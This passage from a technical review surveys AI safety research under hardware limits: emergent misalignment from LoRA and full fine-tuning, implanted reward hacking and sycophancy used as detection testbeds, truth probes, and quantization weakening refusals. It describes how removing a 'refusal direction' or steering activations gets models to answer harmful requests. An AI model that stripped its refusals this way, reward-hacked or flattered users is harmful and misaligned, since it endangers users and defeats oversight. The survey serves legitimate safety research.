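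Their measurements fit this account. Before training, pushing the model's activations towards the persona lowered its prediction error more on insecure code than on secure code. After full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference. LoRA training also moved the activations towards the persona, with a cosine of 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 64, whereas full fine-tuning moved them away (−0.10). But full fine-tuning on secure code moved them away by about the same amount, so this movement isn't a response to the insecure code.

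A lack of storage can't by itself explain why LoRA would take a shortcut. A rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of this model has about 8 million parameters. By Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 17 million bits, or 2,800 for each of the 6,000 examples, which should be enough for short pieces of code. If the shortage explanation is right, a low rank restricts the kind of change LoRA can make, and this matters more than how much information the adapter can hold.

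The learning rates could also explain the result. The team used 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, although the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Relative to the best rate for each method, the full fine-tuning runs therefore used a much higher learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt also tried other rates for full fine-tuning, but none below 0.00001. One result counts against this explanation. At step 11 of a full fine-tuning run, when the model still gave most of its answers in prose, only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, and the share of misaligned answers never rose above that level later.

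#### Openly harmful data

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused emergent misalignment. The same 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for dangerous sports advice. The sports advice was separately rated the most openly harmful dataset, so misalignment doesn't simply increase with how harmful the data looks.

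Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how close the training task is to general misalignment. Giving bad medical advice may be so close that learning it produces broad misalignment under any method, while insecure code may be further away and produce it only through the LoRA shortcut. They acknowledge that their direct measure of this distance barely separates the two datasets. They also didn't test LoRA on the medical data at 32B, so the comparison is incomplete.

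Other models don't follow the same pattern. Researchers have reported that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o, but it had no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code, but its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance. The result therefore applies to one model family, and many of the experiments on its cause used a single seed. The rates are also low enough for a few misjudged answers to matter, although the judging model agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of a sample.

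Whether the remedies worked also depended on the data. Presenting the insecure code in training as a legitimate security exercise lowered misaligned answers in the instruct model from 4.75% to 0%, consistent with the educational control of Betley and colleagues. Blocking the persona direction during LoRA training on code also helped. But when the team pushed a 7B model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%.

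In research on open models, a misalignment rate measured with LoRA depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. In this experiment, changing only the LoRA rank changed the rate by a factor of eight. Full fine-tuning could produce a higher or lower rate.

### Implanting flaws to test detection

To test a method for detecting or removing flaws, researchers need models with known flaws. Training a flaw in with LoRA is convenient because the same model without its adapter serves as an exact control.

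*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a collection of such models, from 7B to 70B, all made with rank-32 adapters on every linear layer. The flaws were:

- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, from about 1,000 examples
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from about 20 examples
- reliance on a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to hold in the training data
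- emergent misalignment.

Twenty examples are few enough to write by hand, so a small group can make its own test cases. The study used five random seeds for each model with 7B to 20B parameters, but only one at 70B because of limited computing power.

Detection methods that work on implanted flaws may not work as well on flaws that arise during a developer's own training. A method that examines weights or activations could detect LoRA's intruder dimensions instead of the flaw. Researchers can check for this by training a second adapter on harmless data and seeing whether the method flags that model too.

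### Which experiments needed LoRA

The table shows the largest model each university team fine-tuned and how much memory full fine-tuning would need at 12 bytes per parameter, not counting activations.

| Study | Largest model | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning | 80 GB GPUs for full fine-tuning | Team also used full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu and colleagues | 8B | 16 GB | 96 GB | 2 | Yes, at 7B |
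| Zong and colleagues | 13B | 26 GB | 156 GB | 2 | Yes |
| Mou and colleagues | 14B | 28 GB | 168 GB | 3 | Yes |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 32B | 64 GB | 384 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Domingues and colleagues | 70B | 140 GB | 840 GB | 11 | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 671B | 1,342 GB | 8,052 GB | 101 | No |

The experiments on models of up to 32B parameters would have fit on one well-equipped university server without LoRA. Hsu and colleagues used 80 GB H100s, and Mou and colleagues had eight 96 GB H20s. On the four 24 GB cards that many academics had in 2024, fine-tuning even a 13B model required LoRA. Full fine-tuning of a 70B model doesn't fit on eight 80 GB GPUs, so a group with one such server can't check whether its LoRA results also hold for full fine-tuning. For a 671B model, even the frozen 16-bit weights are too large for such a server.

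LoRA also let researchers train many more models, such as the 104 adapters at ETH Zürich. But it saves much more memory than computing time, and every adapter still needs testing. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed because extra seeds would have taken substantially more GPU time, so they can't tell how much their results would vary between training runs.

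## Reading the internal activations of large models

Some safety experiments read a model's activations without changing its weights, for example to find out whether the model represents its own claim as false. Reading activations takes much less memory than training, so researchers have often done it without quantization. Quantization is useful to groups that can't fit a model on their GPUs at 16 bits, but it is uncertain how well readings from the quantized model apply to the original.

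### What a probe needs

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the text, for example whether a statement is true. Probing has three steps:

1. Run a set of labelled texts through the model once. This is a forward pass, with no training.
2. At a chosen layer, save the hidden state for one token of each text, usually the last.
3. Train the classifier on the saved numbers and test it on texts it hasn't seen.

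Probing doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes only the memory needed to run the model, which is 140 GB for a 70B model at 16 bits. The forward pass can also stop at the layer being read, so to read layer 40 of an 80-layer model, the GPU has to hold only the first half of the weights, about 70 GB.

The saved data are small. For 10,000 texts and a model with a width of 8,192, one layer takes

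10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 164 MB

and all 80 layers take 13 GB. Saving every token is much more expensive. If each text has 100 tokens, one layer takes 16 GB and all the layers take 1.3 TB.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which has one weight per dimension plus a constant. That makes 8,193 parameters here, few enough to train on a laptop. The main risk is overfitting. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy has to be measured on texts that were not used in training.

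### Truth in a 70B model

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger.

Besides logistic regression, they used a method that needs no training. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as the direction:

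θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe then classifies a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along θ.

Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, in both the 13B and the 70B model. A probe could reach this accuracy by detecting which statements sound likely. To rule that out, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements, where the likely ending is often false. For example, the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets of negated statements.

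They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They added θ to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. For false statements, the effect is

(d_shifted − d_false) / (d_true − d_false)

where d is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it does genuine ones. All the test statements in the table were Spanish translations.

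| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects on the 13B model. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the direction a probe finds. The last row weakens the causal claim, because a direction unrelated to truth also changed many answers. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from likelihood.

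In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface details such as the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Only the 70B model used a common direction for both, so a group limited to 7B models would have missed it.

The study did not use quantization to get this result. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantized but Deceptive?* that earlier studies of lie detection, including this one, all used 16-bit models. At that precision, the full 70B model needs at least two 80 GB GPUs.

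### Refusal as a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied the same subtraction to refusals. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, which had 1.8B to 72B parameters, and subtracted the average hidden states for the harmless instructions from those for the harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position just after the instruction. For each model, they chose the candidate that best controlled refusals on another 32 instructions of each kind.

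Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the team removed the direction from the activations, all 13 models stopped refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of open models is brittle, which is consistent with the evidence from fine-tuning.

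One direction doesn't fully control refusal in every setting. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of 159 harmful requests in a separate test, but with only 4.4% when the developer's standard safety instructions came before the request. Those instructions made almost no difference to Qwen 72B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also disputes the single-direction account.

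Finding the direction takes only 256 forward passes and some averaging. The methods section doesn't give the precision or the GPUs used, so this study isn't evidence for quantization either. The 72B model's weights take up 144 GB at 16 bits, which again requires two 80 GB GPUs.

### Emergent misalignment by steering

Adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs is called activation steering. If x is the hidden state, v the steering vector and α the strength, the model continues with

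x′ = x + αv

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can reproduce the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code. They fine-tuned a model on the code with LoRA, then ran it and the original model on the same 6,000 programming requests, without the answers, and averaged the differences between the two models' hidden states. They then added the resulting vectors to a few middle layers of the original model while it processed a request and generated the first few tokens of its answer.

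The tests used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful and coherent answer for each of the three models with more than 10 billion parameters.

| Model | Test | Original | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Original with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | StrongREJECT | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
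| | HEx-PHI | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| | HEx-PHI | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | StrongREJECT | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| | HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |

In a control experiment on the 27B model, vectors from training on secure code produced no harmful answers. The effect therefore depends on what the vector encodes, not just on disturbing the model.

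The results are sensitive to the settings. In one series on the 27B model, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. At a strength of 5, only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent, so the 0% doesn't show that the model was safe. The table gives 23.3% on StrongREJECT for this model, but a separate comparison of layers gives 33.5% for what appear to be the same layers and strength. That difference is larger than the gap between steering and fine-tuning for this model, so the evidence that steering is worse than fine-tuning is much stronger for the 32B model.

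The tests also use harmful requests, whereas the usual measure of emergent misalignment uses harmless open-ended questions. A model that answers harmful requests may only have stopped refusing them. The steering vectors might work partly by pushing against something like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, but this experiment can't distinguish a loss of refusals from emergent misalignment.

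The vectors come from a model fine-tuned with LoRA, so one loaded copy of the weights can supply both sets of activations, with the adapter switched on or off. The optimizer stored its running averages in 8 bits, which saved a little more memory. The list of training settings doesn't give the precision of the weights or the type of GPU. After the vector is computed, steering needs only the memory to run the model, plus about 10 KB per layer for the vector in the case of the 27B model. Even the 32B model would fit on one 80 GB GPU at 16 bits.

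### Truth probes on a 4-bit model

None of these studies shows that quantization is necessary, but they used better hardware than many groups have. Four 24 GB cards can hold a 32B model at 16 bits, but a 70B model only at 8 bits or fewer. Fu and colleagues ran 4-bit versions of three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on a single 48 GB A6000. Quantization made this possible, but the team examined only the answers of these models and probed only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

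The team compared the original 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-bit AWQ version. They trained probes on true and false statements about five topics, tested them on a sixth, and repeated this until each topic had been the test topic. In both versions, accuracy rose through the lower layers and levelled off near 100%. It stayed near 100% even when the prompt told the model to lie and the model gave false answers.

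Fu and colleagues did find a difference on a second measure, the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. This ratio was highest in the original model, so quantization brought the two groups closer together, though a probe could still separate them. A less distinct property might not have survived quantization as well. The experiment shows that information about truth remains easy to read at 4 bits, but a further test is needed to show that a probe trained on the 4-bit model also works, unchanged, on the original.

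### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form. The network turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths h and then reconstructs x from them:

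h = σ(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here σ is a function that sets many of the strengths to zero, and the W and b terms are learned. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using too many features at once.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing resources than training a probe. For a width of 8,192 and eight times as many features, the encoder and decoder matrices have about 1.07 billion parameters, which take 17 GB at the usual 16 bytes each. A billion tokens of training text would produce 16 TB of activations for a single layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that few of these networks are publicly available. Their collection covers the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, and they used some of its features to steer the models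 towards refusing.

Researchers studying a compressed copy of a model have a strong reason to reuse an autoencoder trained on the original, since this avoids training a new one. Gupte and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B after pruning half of the weights in its main matrices. The original autoencoder reconstructed the pruned model's activations almost as well as one trained on that model. But they did not test quantization, and good reconstruction on average doesn't guarantee that each feature still responds to the same texts.

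### Features that fade under rounding

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through Gemma-2-2B at 16 bits and at lower precisions, and read the activations each time with the same autoencoder. For each of the 7,144 features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its strength in the original model and in the quantized one. Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

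| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features degraded. When perplexity was measured with more context, it also improved at 6 bits, by 3.4%, although only half the features survived. Someone who chose a precision by perplexity alone would have missed the damage to the features.

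Strong features survived quantization much more often than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. This may also explain why truth probes did so well at 4 bits, since a direction that separates simple true and false statements is probably a strong signal.

The percentage of features that survive depends on the layer measured and the threshold for survival. Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, gave a similar result at 6 bits, with 62.4% of features surviving at one layer, but 99.95% survived at an earlier layer. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the 62.4% to 80.1%.

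The Gemma results have a more serious weakness. The 16-bit model had a perplexity of 459 in the main set-up, which is extremely high. Duan attributes this to splitting the text into short blocks, which repeatedly cuts off the model's context. But Pythia-70M, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, had a perplexity of 68 on blocks only twice as long. Even with more context, Gemma's perplexity was 46. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that Gemma wasn't processing the text normally. If so, the improvement in perplexity after rounding might be a side effect of a faulty baseline. The loss of features is less likely to be a side effect, because Pythia showed a similar decline.

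Duan also used a cruder rounding method than most groups do, with a single scale for each row of weights and every weight rounded to the nearest value. NF4 and GPTQ should both preserve more than the 12.4% of features that survived here at 4 bits, but the study doesn't show how many more.

### Neurons under the usual 8-bit and 4-bit methods

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used LLM.int8() and NF4 with double quantization, the methods researchers use to load models. They studied six models from 2.7B to 7B parameters and examined individual neurons in the feedforward layers instead of features from an autoencoder. They found no drastic change that would be a reason to avoid quantized models.

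The clearest result is that quantization barely changed the share of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero for every text. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The share changed just as little in the other models.

Other measures changed more. Singh and Sajjad counted the neurons that contributed most to the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, in three layers of each model. For Llama-2-7B, the count was 1,280 at 16 bits, 1,279 at 8 bits and 1,393 at 4 bits. For Mistral-7B, it was 1,487, 1,479 and 1,113. Most of the loss at 4 bits was in the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142. The number of neuron pairs with nearly the same activity fell by 14% in Phi-2 at 4 bits but rose by 8% in Llama-2-7B. "No drastic change" fits the dead neurons and Llama-2-7B, but it fits Mistral-7B at 4 bits less well.

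These figures are also totals, so they don't show whether the same neurons stayed important. If quantizing Llama-2-7B to 8 bits had replaced half of its important neurons with others, the count would still have been about 1,280. A researcher who has identified a particular neuron or feature needs to know whether it still does the same thing after quantization, which can't be determined from the totals.

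### Comparing the same features in both versions

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different rounding methods, models and kinds of measurement. To reconcile them, researchers would need to repeat Duan's feature-by-feature comparison with NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and LLM.int8(), on models of at least 7B. If nearly all features survive, crude rounding caused most of the damage. If many still fade, Singh and Sajjad's stable totals hide real changes.

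The comparison should also cover the strength of each feature. A constant shift or a change of scale doesn't affect correlation, so a feature that became twice as strong everywhere would still correlate perfectly with the original. A probe with a fixed threshold could then misclassify many texts. Researchers also need a causal test, in which they steer both versions of the model with the same vector and check whether the answers change by the same amount.

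One desktop graphics card is enough for the basic comparison, because an 8B model takes 16 GB at 16 bits and researchers can run the two versions one after the other. For a model with a width of 4,096, the saved activations for 500,000 tokens take about 4 GB per layer. Autoencoders for a model of this size are already available from He and colleagues.

Until someone has done this, the safest choice is to read activations at 16 bits whenever the model fits, and to try 8 bits before 4. A group that has to use a 4-bit model can train its probe on that same copy and limit its claims to that copy. To support claims about the original model, the group can repeat the main measurement at 16 bits on a few hundred texts. Offloading or NDIF can make this possible without more GPUs. This check is most important when a result depends on a weak feature. It isn't needed when a model was released in 4 bits,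 as gpt-oss was, and is studied in that format.

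## Whether a quantized model behaves as safely as the original

A group that measures how often a 4-bit copy of a model refuses harmful requests may learn only about that copy, not about the model its developer released. The safety of these copies also matters in itself. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes such a copy usually checks only its capability.

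### Why ordinary quantization does not protect refusals

GPTQ and similar methods choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this goal is incomplete, because the reconstruction error treats a deviation that turns a refusal into an answer like any other deviation of the same size.

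Such a deviation can be very small. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. Suppose the original model gives a 52% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins an answer. If rounding shifts three percentage points from the refusal to the answer, a model that always picks the most likely word will now answer. The average error over ordinary text will hardly change.

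Wee and colleagues compared four objectives for storing both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits. Minimising the squared error produced the smallest such error, as expected, but also the lowest score on a safety test, 57.2% compared with 62.6% for the original. Quantization need not make a model less safe, but nothing in the procedure prevents it, so researchers have to test each copy.

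### Copies that wrote well but refused less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good text quality justifies skipping safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, including six models of up to 7B parameters in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to 2, and 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies at 4 bits. Nine copies met Kadadekar's definition of "hidden danger", in which text quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, fell by no more than 2 percentage points but the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

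| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

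The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies but none of the 8-, 6- or 5-bit GGUF copies. The common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, had no hidden danger either, although Kadadekar rejected one of its six copies after further safety checks.

Measurements inside the models didn't identify the dangerous copies. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97, even where refusals collapsed. The wording of refusals was a better clue, since copies that refused less often began their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this variation flagged all nine copies and one borderline case, but Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same copies.

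The largest drops are harder to attribute to quantization because the 16-bit baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series, which ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Rounding weights rarely improves a model's text by 8 points, so something else, such as the prompt format, may also have changed and caused some of the lost refusals.

The drops in the table also seem to come from a search for set refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, but only 8 for the 3-bit GGUF format, which puts GGUF below the 10-point threshold. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 answers, and every copy classified as dangerous remained so under its labels. No humans checked the labels. The evidence that quality can remain stable while refusals fall sharply is strong for these small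 models, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain, and the study has no data on models above 7B.

### Smaller and mixed effects

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller changes in two somewhat larger models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 1,067 provocative questions. A 27B language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

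| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists who rated some of the Llama answers found the QUIK copy as safe as the 16-bit original, with 90.8% of its answers safe compared with 90.6%. With 2-bit QuIP#, unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and another 6.3% were gibberish or repeated text.

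Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, reviewed earlier research and found inconsistent results. Some experiments suggested that moderate quantization makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks and that only heavier quantization makes it more vulnerable. In others, the result depended on the kind of attack. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that 4-bit rounding sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness.

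Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that quantization changed their safety little in English. On HEx-PHI's harmful requests, every working quantized copy stayed within three points of its original. Safety declined more in other languages. GPTQ reduced Qwen2.5-7B's safe answers to harmful Arabic prompts from 81.4% to 72.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 31.9% to 15.3%. The researchers counted nonsensical answers separately, so part of this decline may be because the models became worse at Arabic, not less cautious.

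By contrast, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reported that every quantization method they tried seriously reduced safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization and to between 17% and 42% at 4 bits. Even at 8 bits, the figure was between 10% and 42%.

### Why the results differ

#### Training during quantization

Three of the four quantization methods that Chen and colleagues tested also train the model on sample data. Models quantized with one of these, QLoRA, gave harmful answers to 42.3% of requests at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. If rounding had caused most of the damage, the 8-bit model should have been much safer. Training is the more likely cause, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless.

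The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of sample data. When Chen and colleagues used ten openly harmful examples instead of ordinary conversations, the 4-bit QLoRA figure rose to 85.3%. AWQ involves no training, so its results are better evidence of damage from rounding. Its copies gave harmful answers to 17.4% of requests at 4 bits and 10.5% at 8 bits.

#### The exact rounding error

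Kaya tested whether refusals change because of how far the weights moved or the particular way they moved. Kaya used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main tests in advance.

Rounding to 4 bits had opposite effects on two of the models. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, which forced each reply to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The share of replies that continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

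Kaya then built 16-bit models with weights

W + aE

where W is the original weight matrix and E is the error from 4-bit rounding. A value of 1 for a reproduces the quantized model, and −1 applies the same error in reverse. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to a, and the estimated effect switched direction at −1. Shuffled errors and random noise of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact rounding error, which differs between methods and settings. Kaya tried only six such random versions per model, though, and for Llama the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the real effect.

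This could explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often after AWQ or GPTQ. Kaya found no clear change in compliance with AWQ, but with GPTQ compliance fell 5.2 points, the opposite of Kadadekar's result. The two studies used different prompts and different implementations of both methods, so the method's name alone isn't enough to predict how a quantized model will behave.

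#### Model size

In Kadadekar's data, refusals fell by 55 to 68 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the models below 3B in the table, but by 12 to 16 points in those of Mistral-7B. Small models may have less redundancy to absorb rounding errors. But these models also differ in their training, and none of the studies compares small and large models from the same family closely enough to separate the effect of size from that of training. Little can be inferred from these results about the 70B models that university groups most need to quantize.

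#### The test

Some safety tests, such as SafetyBench, don't measure refusals. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with the refusal direction removed, and both scored 73.9%. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, a GPTQ copy of the same model scored 34.7% on SafetyBench, compared with 76.5% for the original, although its rate of harmful answers to direct requests was less than two points higher.

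Automatic classifiers can also wrongly rate a broken model's output as harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues found that one method made Gemma-7B produce only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two classifiers rated all of its answers as harmful.

### Unlearned information that returns

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that 4-bit copies of unlearned models tend to recover the removed knowledge, while 8-bit copies behave much like the full-precision models. Wee and colleagues report recovery of up to 83% of the unlearned information.

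The likely reason is that the changes unlearning makes to most weights, like those from a merged QLoRA adapter, are too small to survive 4-bit rounding. Suppose a weight moves from 0.023 to 0.021, and the nearest 4-bit values are 0.02 and 0.03. Both numbers round to 0.02, so the quantized model loses the change. With 8 bits, the steps are about 16 times finer, and the two numbers stay distinct.

A test at 16 bits therefore can't show that an unlearned model is safe to release, because anyone who downloads it can make a 4-bit copy. Safety training might be vulnerable in the same way, since it also changes an existing model. But rounding made Kaya's Llama model refuse more, so rounding doesn't always push a model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

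### Three repairs

#### Q-resafe

The method of Chen and colleagues repairs a model after quantization. It works in four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. Label the original's answer y₊ as preferred and the quantized model's answer y₋ as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the weight affects the answers. Select the top 60%.
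3. Train a LoRA adapter to make the preferred answers more likely, changing only the selected weights. Repeat the selection every 1,000 steps.
4. Round the adapter's changes and add them to the quantized weights.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

Here x is the prompt, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the quantized model before the repair, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far π may move from π₀.

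On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair reduced harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Preference training accounts for most of the reduction. On a QLoRA copy, it reached 2.4% with or without the selection of weights, but took 3.8 GPU-hours without the selection and 1.2 with it.

#### Contrastive alignment loss

Wee and colleagues change the objective of quantization itself. Before rounding, their method rescales and rotates the weights and activations in ways that would cancel out at full precision. It chooses these transformations by minimising

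L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quantized) − 0.75 × KL(p_base ‖ p_quantized)

where each p is a model's probabilities for the next token and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, using the chat model's 500 likeliest tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training, using the 500 tokens on which the base and chat models differ most. GPTQ then rounds the weights.

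The method needs no safety data, only 128 samples of Wikipedia text. For Llama-2-7B it took 26 minutes on an A100, four minutes more than the method it builds on. It raised the SafetyBench score of a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B from 57.5% to 60.1%, closing about half of the gap to the original model's 62.6%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the score was only 58.1% when the factor was 0.5 instead of 0.75, and 59.0% when it was 1. SafetyBench also can't show whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. In a separate jailbreak test on Qwen2-7B, the method did better than the alternatives.

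#### Q-realign

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They first train a linear probe for each layer of the original model, which separates its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. They then quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time and adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers. For harmless requests, the adjustment keeps the layer's output close to what it was. For harmful requests, it minimises

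log(1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

where h is the quantized activation and w and b are the probe's parameters. This pushes h further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary, where the original model would have refused.

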